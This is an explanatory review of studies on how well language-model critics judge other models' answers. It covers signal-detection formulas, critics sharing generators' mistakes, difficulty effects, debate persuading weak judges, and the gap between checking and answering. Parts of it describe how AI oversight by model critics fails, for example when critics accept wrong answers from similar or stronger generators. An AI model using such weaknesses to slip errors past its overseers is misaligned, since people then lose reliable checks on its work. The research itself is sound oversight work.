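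Critics and generators often learn from similar data, though, so they may make the same mistakes much more often than the second assumption allows. If the critic endorses a share ρ of wrong answers, the AUROC is ½(1 + s − ρ). Here is the same critic with ρ at 10%, as the model assumes, and at 40%:

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
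| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| d′ | 1.81 | 0.78 |
| c | −0.38 | 0.14 |

The critic solves as many questions as before, but it has lost more than half of its sensitivity. Its criterion has also changed sign, so it looks lenient, but only because it makes the same mistakes as the generator. If ρ is as high as s, the AUROC is only 0.5. In this model, a critic has to solve more than 1/k of the questions to be of any use, but it can do that and still be useless.

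### Critics that react only to difficulty

A critic can get an AUROC well above 0.5 without reading the answers. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the generator gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A critic that rejects every answer to a hard question rejects 88% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. Its AUROC is 0.81, even though it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

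Variation in difficulty also inflates the AUROC of a critic that does solve the question and compare answers. Suppose the answers are free text, and the critic, like the generator, solves 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, it solves 60% overall, so the formula gives 0.80. But the AUROC over all the answers is 0.875, because most right answers belong to easy questions, which the critic can usually solve too.

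Chen, Wei and colleagues remove this effect by comparing right and wrong answers only within the same question. A critic that reacts only to difficulty gives both answers the same score, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5. The critic that solves and compares gets 0.74. This is below 0.80 because each question is weighted by its number of right–wrong pairs, and easy questions, which the generator nearly always gets right, have few of them.

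Which figure matters depends on how the critic is used. A critic that only notices hard questions can help a company decide which answers to send to a human, but it can't help someone choose among 64 candidate proofs of one theorem, because the question is equally hard for all of them.

### How the formula fared

To test the formula, Chen, Wei and colleagues used answers that Claude Haiku produced while an optimiser was rewriting its instructions. The optimiser kept a rewrite if it scored better against the known answers, regardless of the critics' scores. The main critic, Claude Sonnet, judged 210 answers to research mathematics questions with five options, 360 free-text answers to factual questions, and 198 answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions with four options. Haiku also judged the factual and GPQA-Diamond answers. The researchers measured s by having each critic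 answer the questions itself.

| Task | Critic | s | Predicted AUROC | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research maths | Sonnet | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.49 (within question) |
| Factual questions | Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.74 (within question) |
| Factual questions | Haiku | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.63 (within question) |
| Graduate science | Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 (all answers) |
| Graduate science | Haiku | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.79 (all answers) |

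On research mathematics, Sonnet solved little more than the 20% of problems it would get right by guessing, and it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The view predicts this, and an AUROC of 0.8 would have been very hard to reconcile with it. But with 210 answers, the margin of error is too wide to distinguish the measured AUROC of 0.49 from the predicted 0.54. The estimate of Sonnet's s may also be too low, since Haiku, normally the weaker model, got 41% of its answers right with the optimiser's help.

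The results on factual questions fit the view less well. Haiku solved slightly more of these questions than Sonnet but was much worse at judging the answers. Shared mistakes could explain this, because the answers Haiku judged also came from Haiku. By the formula, Haiku would then have had to endorse about 37% of wrong answers, compared with 10% for Sonnet.

Chen, Wei and colleagues treat the predicted AUROC as an upper limit, since shared mistakes and random noise both lower the score. On graduate science questions, Haiku exceeded this limit. They suggest that the difficulty effect raised its score, because each question had only one answer and so answers to the same question could not be compared. They also suggest that seeing a candidate answer may have helped Haiku solve the question.

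A third possibility is that the limit doesn't hold for graded scores. Suppose a critic's first choice among four options is right 70% of the time and its second choice 20% of the time. If it gives its first choice the lowest suspicion score and its second choice the next lowest, its AUROC is 0.85, above the 0.80 that the formula allows. This can happen because a critic that is wrong about the answer may still have some idea which alternatives are plausible.

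The test also depends on how we measure s. Sonnet got 84% of the graduate science questions right counting only finished attempts, and 63% counting unfinished ones as wrong. On a similar but less widely used set of questions, it got 55%. These figures put the limit at 0.89, 0.75 and 0.70, and the observed 0.74 exceeds only the last. The limit is hard to refute if we can always explain a result above it by saying that s was really higher.

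Four critics from other developers showed a similar pattern. They solved 8% to 21% of the research mathematics questions, with AUROCs from 0.31 to 0.57. Two of these scores are well below chance, although the researchers describe them all as near-random. Qwen-7B solved 21% of the questions, for which the formula gives an AUROC of 0.51, but it scored 0.32. If the formula's model of how critics judge is correct, Qwen-7B endorsed 57% of the wrong answers and only 21% of the right ones.

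In a small pilot, the researchers let critics decide which rewrites the optimiser kept. On mathematics, Haiku's final score was 0.24 with a critic that couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.35 when the optimiser chose at random. On factual questions, a critic that could separate them never accepted a harmful rewrite, but it rejected 44% of the good ones. The final score was 0.83, no better than the 0.88 from random choice. Each setup was run only two or three times, so the pilot shows at most that a critic can pass the test and still be of little practical help.

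### Other evidence that judging follows solving

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 1,200 answers to questions on finance, mathematics and reasoning. Five models then acted as critics. They saw pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. This pairing removes both the difficulty effect and response bias. The table gives each critic's agreement with the experts (0 is chance) on questions the critic had answered correctly and on questions it had answered wrongly.

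| Critic | Solved, no reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, own answer as reference | Failed, expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The best evidence for the view is that every critic did much worse on the questions it had failed, and that giving it an expert's answer recovered most or all of the loss. The critics could evidently read and compare the answers, so they did worse because they lacked the solution.

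But the figures in the second column are too high to fit the strict version of the model. In that version, a critic whose own answer is wrong would reject the right answer for not matching it, so it should do no better than chance on those questions, yet four of the five critics did. Some may have solved the question on the second attempt. The experts also marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong, so a critic that failed a question may have known most of the solution. Four of the critics did worse when they had to use their own wrong answer as the reference, which suggests that they had been doing something more useful than comparing answers with it.

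In *JudgeBench* (2024), Tan, Zhuang and colleagues asked four models to pick the right answer in 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, and also to solve the questions themselves. Overall, each model's two scores were close. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions and picked the right answer in 57% of pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% and 64%. These similar scores mean less than they seem to, because a model is far more likely to pick the right answer from a pair by luck than to solve a hard problem that way.

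The results differed by subject. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 59% of the problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly. That fits the view, since a critic that solved 59% and guessed on the rest would score between 69% and 80%, depending on how consistent its guesses were when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. In coding, being able to solve a problem was clearly not enough, since GPT-4o solved 74% of the problems but judged only 60% of the pairs correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64% but judged only 26% correctly. One reason may be that two correct programs can look completely different, so a critic that has written its own can't simply check for a match.

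*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence that conflicts most with this view. Its 11 critics scored far better on questions they could solve, but much of that gap arose because other models also tended to get those questions right and the critics leaned towards accepting answers. After controlling for whether the answer was right, the correlation between solving a question and correctly judging an answer to it was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of critic and question set, and never above 0.5.

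Lin and colleagues then gave each critic its own earlier answer as a reference to compare against, which is how critics already judge under the model. The correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. We would expect a smaller change if the critics had already been solving and comparing. But part of the rise is built in, because the reference was the same attempt that the researchers had used to measure solving. A critic that solves the question again may get a different result.

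A critic that follows the three assumptions accepts fewer answers than are right, unless the generator does worse than guessing. But on one large set of multiple-choice questions, the critics in *Do Before You Judge* accepted a share of answers 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. This could be because the critics make the same mistakes as the generator, or because they accept an answer when they find nothing wrong with it.

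Even if critics don't solve and compare by themselves, making them do so can help. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested three ways of using one small model to check another's answers. They asked it whether the answer was right, had it write its own answer and looked for a match, or measured how improbable it found the generator's wording. These are the average AUROCs:

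| Method | Multiple choice | Trivia | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Compare with the critic's own answer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Measure how improbable the answer is | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The first method didn't let the critic reason, so comparing it with the second is not quite fair. But the third method was just as quick as the first, and on multiple-choice and trivia questions it did almost as well as a full solution. So the critic's yes-or-no reply left out evidence it had about these answers.

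### How often critics share the generator's mistakes

On this view, a critic's value depends on both its skill and how far its mistakes overlap with the generator's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap for nine critics and 39 generators. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that could remain:

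similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Their version also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so two models that choose different wrong answers do not count as agreeing.

The critics then judged free-text answers without a reference. They accepted more answers from generators that resembled them, and the correlation between resemblance and acceptance remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the generators' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, but 67% of those from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. These rates combine right and wrong answers, so a critic that resembles the generator may be accepting more of its wrong answers, more of its right ones, or both.

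Krumdick and colleagues did separate the two kinds of error. The critics they tested missed more mistakes in their own answers than in other models' answers, and the gap was especially large when a critic had no reference or used its own answer as one.

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a critic from another developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or built on the same base model, were more likely to give the same wrong answer. In Gorbett and Jana's multiple-choice tests, models of similar size from different families made some of the best pairs, and a larger gap in accuracy didn't help. But when Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions that came with a supporting text, the method based on improbable wording had an AUROC of only 0.42 for separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with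 0.85 for Mistral's own uncertainty.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined mistakes in verdicts instead of answers, and found that critics from different providers were about as correlated as critics from the same one. The average correlation among ten critics was 0.21. By the usual formula for correlated votes, such a panel is equivalent to only about three and a half independent critics.

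The problem doesn't seem to go away with more capable models. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the same trend. A better critic solves more questions, which raises s, but if the generator has improved too, ρ may also rise.

### Critics that adopt the generator's reasoning

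Even a critic with different knowledge may make the generator's mistake after reading its explanation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger ones on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids. When the generator argued for its answer, critics became more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. Most of the critics' errors on the grid puzzles came from adopting the generator's rule.

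This breaks the model's first assumption, with good and bad effects. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, and a correct explanation can show such a critic a rule it would never have found. A wrong explanation can lead it to the generator's wrong answer. (The accounts that made critics stricter in the restaurant tasks claimed that someone had checked the answer, whereas these explain how to reach it.)

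The researchers also had another copy of the generator review the answer and pass its review to the critic. In three of five pairs of models, this cut the share of wrong answers that the critic accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in false alarms. It made no difference in the other two pairs, where the reviewer was no better than the critic at spotting wrong answers and the critic often summarised the review instead of checking it. When the small critic gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a reviewer, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

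### Where the model stops applying

Chen, Wei and colleagues limit their model to questions with a single correct answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. An expert's rubric gives the critic a standard independent of its own solution, although *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that critics' mistakes stayed correlated even when they had a rubric. A critic can also run a program against tests, or, as *ProfBench* (2025) points out, check a completed Sudoku grid without being able to solve the puzzle.

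Partial checks can work even for plain arithmetic. Since 24 is a multiple of 3, so is 17 × 24, and the digits of the product must add up to a multiple of 3. If the proposed answer is 418, its digits add up to 13, so a critic can reject it without doing the multiplication. The same check would not catch 438, which is also wrong but has digits that add up to 15.

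## The view that checking is easier than answering

The digit test catches 418 because testing a product can take less work than computing it. Many researchers think checking is usually easier, so they expect a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them. They call the difference the generation-verification gap, but the phrase covers several advantages. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three. It may be easier to recognise a fact than to recall it, to check a computation than to find it, or to judge quality than to produce it. A model could have any one of these advantages without the others.

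### Recognising a fact and recalling it

A critic that has never learned Australia's capital can't tell whether "Sydney" is the right answer, but a critic may have learned a fact it can't produce. People often recognise a name they couldn't recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found something similar in 13 language models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first.

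Models had particular trouble when a question reversed the order in which the source gave a fact. A model might know where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. When the reversed questions came with four options, the models did no worse on them than on the direct ones. This is good evidence that models can recognise answers they can't produce, though the size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two completion tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four versions of the question.

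Nobody outside the companies that build commercial models knows how often those models saw a given fact in training. Davidson and colleagues therefore taught eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models trained on ten differently worded statements of each fact. After each pass through the statements, the researchers asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure.

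All eight models learned to check the invented facts before they could produce them. At one stage, a model could judge answers well above chance while producing almost no right ones. The gap usually closed with more training, but it never did for Phi-4 Mini, a small model. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, the ability to produce the facts collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off, at a higher level in larger models.

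The researchers also rewrote the statements so that each fact had a new answer. The models then produced the new answer, but when checking answers they accepted both the new one and the old. A critic that solved the problem and compared answers would have rejected the old one, so this is direct evidence that these models judged in some other way. In some cases it is less clear that accepting both was a mistake, because a disease can have two cures and the new statements didn't say that Hoibalbali had stopped working.

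The tests of rejection also leave some doubt about what the models had learned. The researchers asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, to check that a model hadn't started saying it cures everything, and the models continued to reject such claims. But a model could reject them based on what it knows about malaria, without having learned which invented drug cures which invented disease.

Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced, on real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. These facts differ in how much people write about them. The models could produce and check the best-known facts, but could do neither for the most obscure. They could check some facts in between but not reliably produce them.

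Basketball games from around 2013 fall in this middle range. GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 2.0 and a c of −0.17. A critic that judged correctly whenever it could produce the score and guessed otherwise would be right on 75% of a balanced set. GPT 5.4 was right on 84%, a difference larger than the margin of error. It may have retained part of a result, such as who won, which is enough to reject some wrong scores but not to produce the right one.

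How useful this advantage is depends on how many of the proposed answers are wrong. Davidson and colleagues correct for guessing by subtracting the accuracy of a critic that always gives the more common verdict. If α is the share of answers that are wrong, the corrected value is

(1 − α)(1 − F) + αH − max(α, 1 − α)

For the 2013 games, this is 0.34 when half of the proposed scores are wrong. It is −0.09 when only a tenth are wrong, because GPT 5.4 would be right 81% of the time, while accepting every score would be right 90% of the time.

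More reasoning did not improve the models' overall ability to produce or check these facts. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements, which suggests they applied a more lenient criterion. The gap between producing and checking facts was wider in smaller versions of the models, partly because of refusals to answer. GPT 5.4 Nano refused most requests to produce the less well-known facts but still judged statements about them.

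Davidson and colleagues also tested whether models accept superseded answers, using weekly music charts. Both models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same chart position in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from the top ten. This could be the same confusion of old and new facts, or it could reflect incomplete knowledge of the chart. Songs often stay near the same position from one week to the next, so a song from a neighbouring week is a reasonable guess for a model that has only partly learned the chart.

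### Checking a computation and finding it

For reasoning problems, the argument doesn't depend on memory. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that a generator has to find a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, and may have to abandon many attempts first, while a critic only has to check whether each step in one finished chain is valid.

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied the difference in difficulty between checking a solution and finding one. For many puzzles, a computer can check a finished solution quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. Nobody has proved that no quick way exists, because whether P and NP are different classes of problem remains open. Davidson and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that finding a solution is "provably harder" for many such problems.

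An easy check of the finished answer also doesn't guarantee an easy check of each step. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove this with a simple construction. Take a complicated logical formula ψ, where it is hard to tell whether any assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies it. Now set a new puzzle that adds one variable, x:

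x is true, or ψ is satisfied

Suppose a puzzle asks for values that make the formula "x or ψ" true, where ψ is a logical formula that doesn't contain x. Anyone can check a finished solution by plugging in the values, and the puzzle has a solution because setting x to true is enough. But if a solver begins by setting x to false, the puzzle is still solvable only if ψ can be satisfied. A critic that could always judge this step quickly could also solve the hard problem of deciding whether ψ can be satisfied. The same difficulty can arise when a critic reviews an AI agent's plan halfway through, because it may be easy to see that a step is allowed but very hard to see whether the plan can still succeed after it.

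These results describe how the work grows as problems get larger, so experiments are needed to find out how well a particular language model will check a particular answer.

### An early scaling result

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much models gain from filtering their own answers. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each one once. The researchers discarded the low-scoring answers and calculated how much more accurate the remaining ones were. They called this gain the generation-verification gap, so the term does not refer here to the difference between checking accuracy and answering accuracy.

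If a share p of the answers to a question is right, and the critic has hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the gain is

p(1 − p)(H − F) / [p(1 − F) + (1 − p)(1 − H)]

Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement, 1 − p.

The tests used models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, all now long out of date, on school and competition mathematics. The smallest models gained nothing from nearly all the checking methods, though they could solve some of the problems. One exception was a method that, with a well-chosen threshold, gave the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 a gain of 3.4 points. For some methods, such as reasoning about an answer and then scoring it from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. The plain gap showed no such trend.

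The relative gap, like the gap Kadavath and colleagues measured, can rise with model size even if the critic stays the same. The table shows what happens when critic A, with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, filters answers from three generators.

| Answers that are right | Gain from filtering | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 points | 0.30 |
| 50% | 34 points | 0.68 |
| 90% | 8 points | 0.79 |

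Larger models answer more questions correctly, which alone raises the relative gap. Their mistakes may also be harder to spot, which would lower it, so the trend doesn't show how sensitivity changed. A better test in the same paper kept the generator fixed and varied the critic. The gain fell as the generator grew but rose with the critic's pretraining computation, which suggests that larger models were better critics.

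On trivia questions, filtering raised accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues concluded that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking adds nothing. Davidson and colleagues reply that these models had seen the facts often enough for the gap between checking and answering to close. That can't fully explain the result for the model that got most questions wrong, unless nearly all the facts it missed were also ones it couldn't check.

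Another explanation comes from the difference between the two definitions. Filtering can help only if a model's 128 answers include both right and wrong ones. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gains nothing, even if it would recognise the right answer when someone else proposed it. So a gain near zero on trivia is compatible with the recognition that Davidson and colleagues found.

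Sudoku should be an ideal case for this view, because checking a finished grid only requires making sure that no number repeats in a row, column or block. Song and colleagues used small puzzles with four rows and four columns. Filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 from 9% to 26%, but it did not improve the smaller models' accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2% of the puzzles, and critic A would have raised that to about 10%, so the check was evidently too hard for that model.

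A more recent experiment shows a larger practical benefit. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano write eight candidate fixes for each of 500 software problems. A single attempt succeeded on 67.0% of the problems, and at least one of the eight candidates succeeded on 79.0%. Choosing among the candidates with critics and side-by-side comparisons, without seeing the hidden tests, raised the success rate to 76.4%, achieving 78% of the gain possible with a perfect critic.

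Some of the benefit from checking may come from having more information. On a fixed set of another model's candidates, the judge recovered 24% of the possible gain without access to the surrounding code and 40% with it.

### Olympiad proofs

An expert may need only minutes to check a proof that took a gifted student hours to find. If the same is true of language models, a fairly weak model might be able to check proofs that it could not write. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge AI-written proofs of olympiad problems without a reference solution. In most of the tests, a proof counted as correct only if human experts had given it all 7 marks.

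Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Naik and colleagues consider this a small difference given how much the models differ in size. But the average of the miss and false-alarm rates falls by nearly half, from 23.4% to 12.3%, and for unbiased critics the two scores correspond to d′ values of about 1.5 and 2.3. The paper's claim that frontier models are much better at solving such problems relies on other benchmarks. Without each model's success rate on the same problems, we can't tell how much easier checking was than proving.

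The small models accepted flawed proofs more often than the frontier models did. Their miss rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while the two groups' false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. Leniency alone can't explain this, because a more lenient critic would also raise fewer false alarms. For example, if the frontier models missed 10% of flawed proofs and rejected 15% of correct ones, their d′ would be 2.3 and their c would be −0.12. If the small models missed 23.3% and rejected 16.1%, their d′ would be 1.7 and their c would be 0.13.

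The small models were also less consistent. When the researchers asked each model to judge the same proof three times, the share of proofs with three matching verdicts was up to 25 percentage points lower for small models than for frontier ones.

Prompt wording mattered more than the choice of model. A strict prompt that demanded step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, because the model rejected far more correct proofs. For a critic with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.3, moving the decision criterion (c) from 0 to −2 alone would cause a loss of that size.

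Naik and colleagues then used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. At least one of 12 prompts, such as one that asks the model to try to repair the proof, led it to the right error in 137 of them. The strictest single prompt did so in 108. They take this as evidence that small models have the necessary mathematical ability but don't use it reliably. However, trying 12 prompts also gives a critic 12 chances to reject a correct proof, and one of these prompts rejected 37% of correct proofs.

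For practical use, they combined the verdicts from 12 calls and accepted a proof if at least 8 were positive. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and the share of consistent verdicts from 76.8% to 92.0%. Both misses and false alarms fell, so combining the calls did more than shift the threshold for accepting a proof. Some of the gain probably came from averaging out random variation, as when Liu took a majority vote over three calls. The method also required the small model to read every proof 12 times.

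### Judging quality and producing it

People can recognise a great novel without being able to write one, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of language models. They cite an earlier study in which models preferred the output of stronger models to their own. In Hong's test of work at Epoch AI, by contrast, models preferred their own output to better work by people. Neither study gives a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, because there is no agreed answer to which work is better. The argument about quality therefore has much less support than the arguments about facts and computation.

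In 2023, West and colleagues argued that models are better at producing than at judging, so a model may create what it can't understand. They called this the generative AI paradox. Davidson and colleagues think it concerns a different class of task from recalling facts, and they regard it as an open question why models are better at producing in one class and at judging in the other. The evidence came from 2023 models, so it is a reason to test current models for the same pattern but doesn't show that they have it.

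One possible explanation is that some tasks have many right answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, point out that comparing a proposed answer with one's own is reliable only if the question has a single right answer. Suppose the task is to draw two networks of points and lines that differ in structure, not just in how they are drawn. Producing an example is easy, because any two networks with different numbers of lines will do. Checking someone else's example can be much harder if both networks have the same number of lines.

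### Picking, checking and producing

The main evidence that checking is not generally easier than answering comes from the same paper. Chandak and colleagues gave models the same questions in three forms. The models had to pick the right answer from all the options, judge whether each option was correct when shown one at a time, or produce the answer without seeing any options. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects and has up to ten options per question, and from the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems.

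Picking the right answer was much easier than producing or checking one. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to have almost mastered both sets of problems when they could pick. Even the largest models tested, with 32 billion parameters, produced the right answer only about 60% of the time. Checking was nearly as hard as producing, and smaller models were worse at it. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B produced the right answer to about 52% of the problems and passed the checking test on about 50%.

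The ease of picking an answer from a list shouldn't count as evidence that checking is easier than answering, because the options contain clues. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among MMLU-Pro's options without seeing the questions, and it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. In one question the right option was much longer than the others, and in another it was the only one without a unit. A critic that sees only one answer can't make such comparisons.

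The result for checking is harder to interpret, because a model passed a question only if it judged every option correctly. A critic that was right about each option 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 60% of questions with ten options (0.95¹⁰). Its d′ of 3.3 would be excellent, but its checking score would be the same as the answering score of a model that answers 60% of questions correctly.

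A critic that solved 60% of the questions and accepted only the option matching its own answer would also pass on exactly 60% of them, but it would reject 40% of right answers. The pass rate alone can't distinguish the two critics, though separate hit and false-alarm rates could.

Two other findings are evidence against the idea that critics only solve the question themselves and compare answers. A critic that did this would pass the checking test on mostly the same questions it could answer. But for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, the agreement between the two outcomes was only 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though random variation between attempts could explain some of the mismatch. Unless such a critic often shared the generator's mistakes, its errors would also mostly be false alarms. Yet when DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged free-text answers without a reference, more than 80%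 of their errors were misses.

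## What happens when critics and generators both improve

Developers replace critics and generators every few months, so a hit rate measured on last year's pair may not hold for this year's. If a critic solves the problem and compares answers, its AUROC is ½(1 + s − ρ), where s is its solving skill and ρ is the share of wrong answers it endorses. Its AUROC then rises only if s grows faster than ρ. If checking is instead easier than answering, a critic should keep up with a generator of equal strength, because noticing an error should take less skill than avoiding one.

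Studies of this question measure three different curves:

- The critic curve shows how d′ changes when better critics judge the same answers.
- The generator curve shows how d′ changes when the same critic judges answers from better generators.
- The joint curve shows how d′ changes when the critic and the generator improve together.

For small steps, the slope of the joint curve is the sum of the slopes for improving the critic alone and improving the generator alone. If a better critic raises d′ by 0.5 and a better generator lowers it by 0.3, improving both raises d′ by 0.2. If the better generator instead lowers d′ by 0.7, improving both lowers it by 0.2, even though each new critic is better than the last.

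### The first comparison across model sizes

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, first compared how well models of different sizes generate answers, detect flaws and describe them. They trained five OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write a critique describing a flaw. One summary set a story about "king Steve" in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story took place in a video game.

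The models criticised each other's summaries as well as their own, which gave a version of all three curves. People found critiques helpful more often when a stronger model wrote them, and less often when a stronger model had written the summary. When models criticised their own summaries, people found the stronger models' critiques helpful more often, so the joint curve rose.

That result doesn't account for false alarms. A model had to write a critique even of a perfect summary, so the measure is similar to a hit rate, except that the model must also name the flaw. The trend was less clear on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

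Saunders and colleagues also measured how much flaw detection and critiquing each helped in choosing between two answers by the same model. One method picked the answer that the model's own flaw detector preferred, and the other picked the answer whose critique a person judged less severe. Both usually beat a random choice, and their advantage may have grown slightly with model strength. For summaries, the detector beat the critiques by about the same margin at every model size, which Saunders and colleagues took as a sign that even large models had knowledge of flaws that their critiques didn't express. For addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better than the detector.

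Like the gaps that Kadavath and colleagues and Song and colleagues measured, this advantage can grow with no gain in sensitivity. If a share p of a model's answers is right, and its detector ranks a right answer above a wrong one with probability A, choosing between two answers raises accuracy by

p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

Under 15% of the weakest models' summaries had no flaw that people found, compared with over 30% of the strongest models'. If A stays at 0.8, raising p from 15% to 30% would increase the gain from 8 points to 13.

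### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, ran a much larger comparison. They used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, as both generators and critics. The 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. Each model answered every problem 64 times. The critics then judged eight of each model's answers to each problem, half of them correct where possible, without seeing a reference answer.

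Critics that were better at solving the problems generally had higher balanced accuracy. On problems of medium difficulty, which 40% to 50% of attempts solved, the relationship was nearly linear (r > 0.9). On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65. In one band of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy near 0.7. By the solve-and-compare formula, Qwen2.5-72B could reach 0.7 only if it never endorsed a wrong answer, so it probably also got evidence in some other way.

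Zhou and colleagues think the plateau occurred because even their best models often failed these problems. If so, it may reflect the limits of these models more than the nature of hard problems in general. None of the 15 models is close to the current frontier, and newer models can solve many problems that these could not.

Solving skill also did not explain the differences between critics on the easiest maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, but their balanced accuracy as critics differed by about 0.1.

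Harder problems mainly produced more false alarms, while hit rates showed no clear trend. In one case, GPT-4o calculated a probability as 1/5 and rejected the right answer, 1/3, because it didn't match. In 39% of GPT-4o's false alarms on hard problems, its own solution contained a mistake of this kind. On hard reasoning problems with three options, some critics did worse than chance. This is possible under the formula because a critic that never finds the right answer rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.25.

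The generator's strength mattered most for hits, the wrong answers that a critic rejects. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. In all three subject areas, nearly every critic rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as generators got stronger. The much larger Qwen3-235B did too when Zhou and colleagues tested it on maths.

The proposed explanation is that weak generators make surface errors, such as contradictions and bad arithmetic, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A separate model that classified 98,782 wrong answers found fewer surface errors in those from stronger generators.

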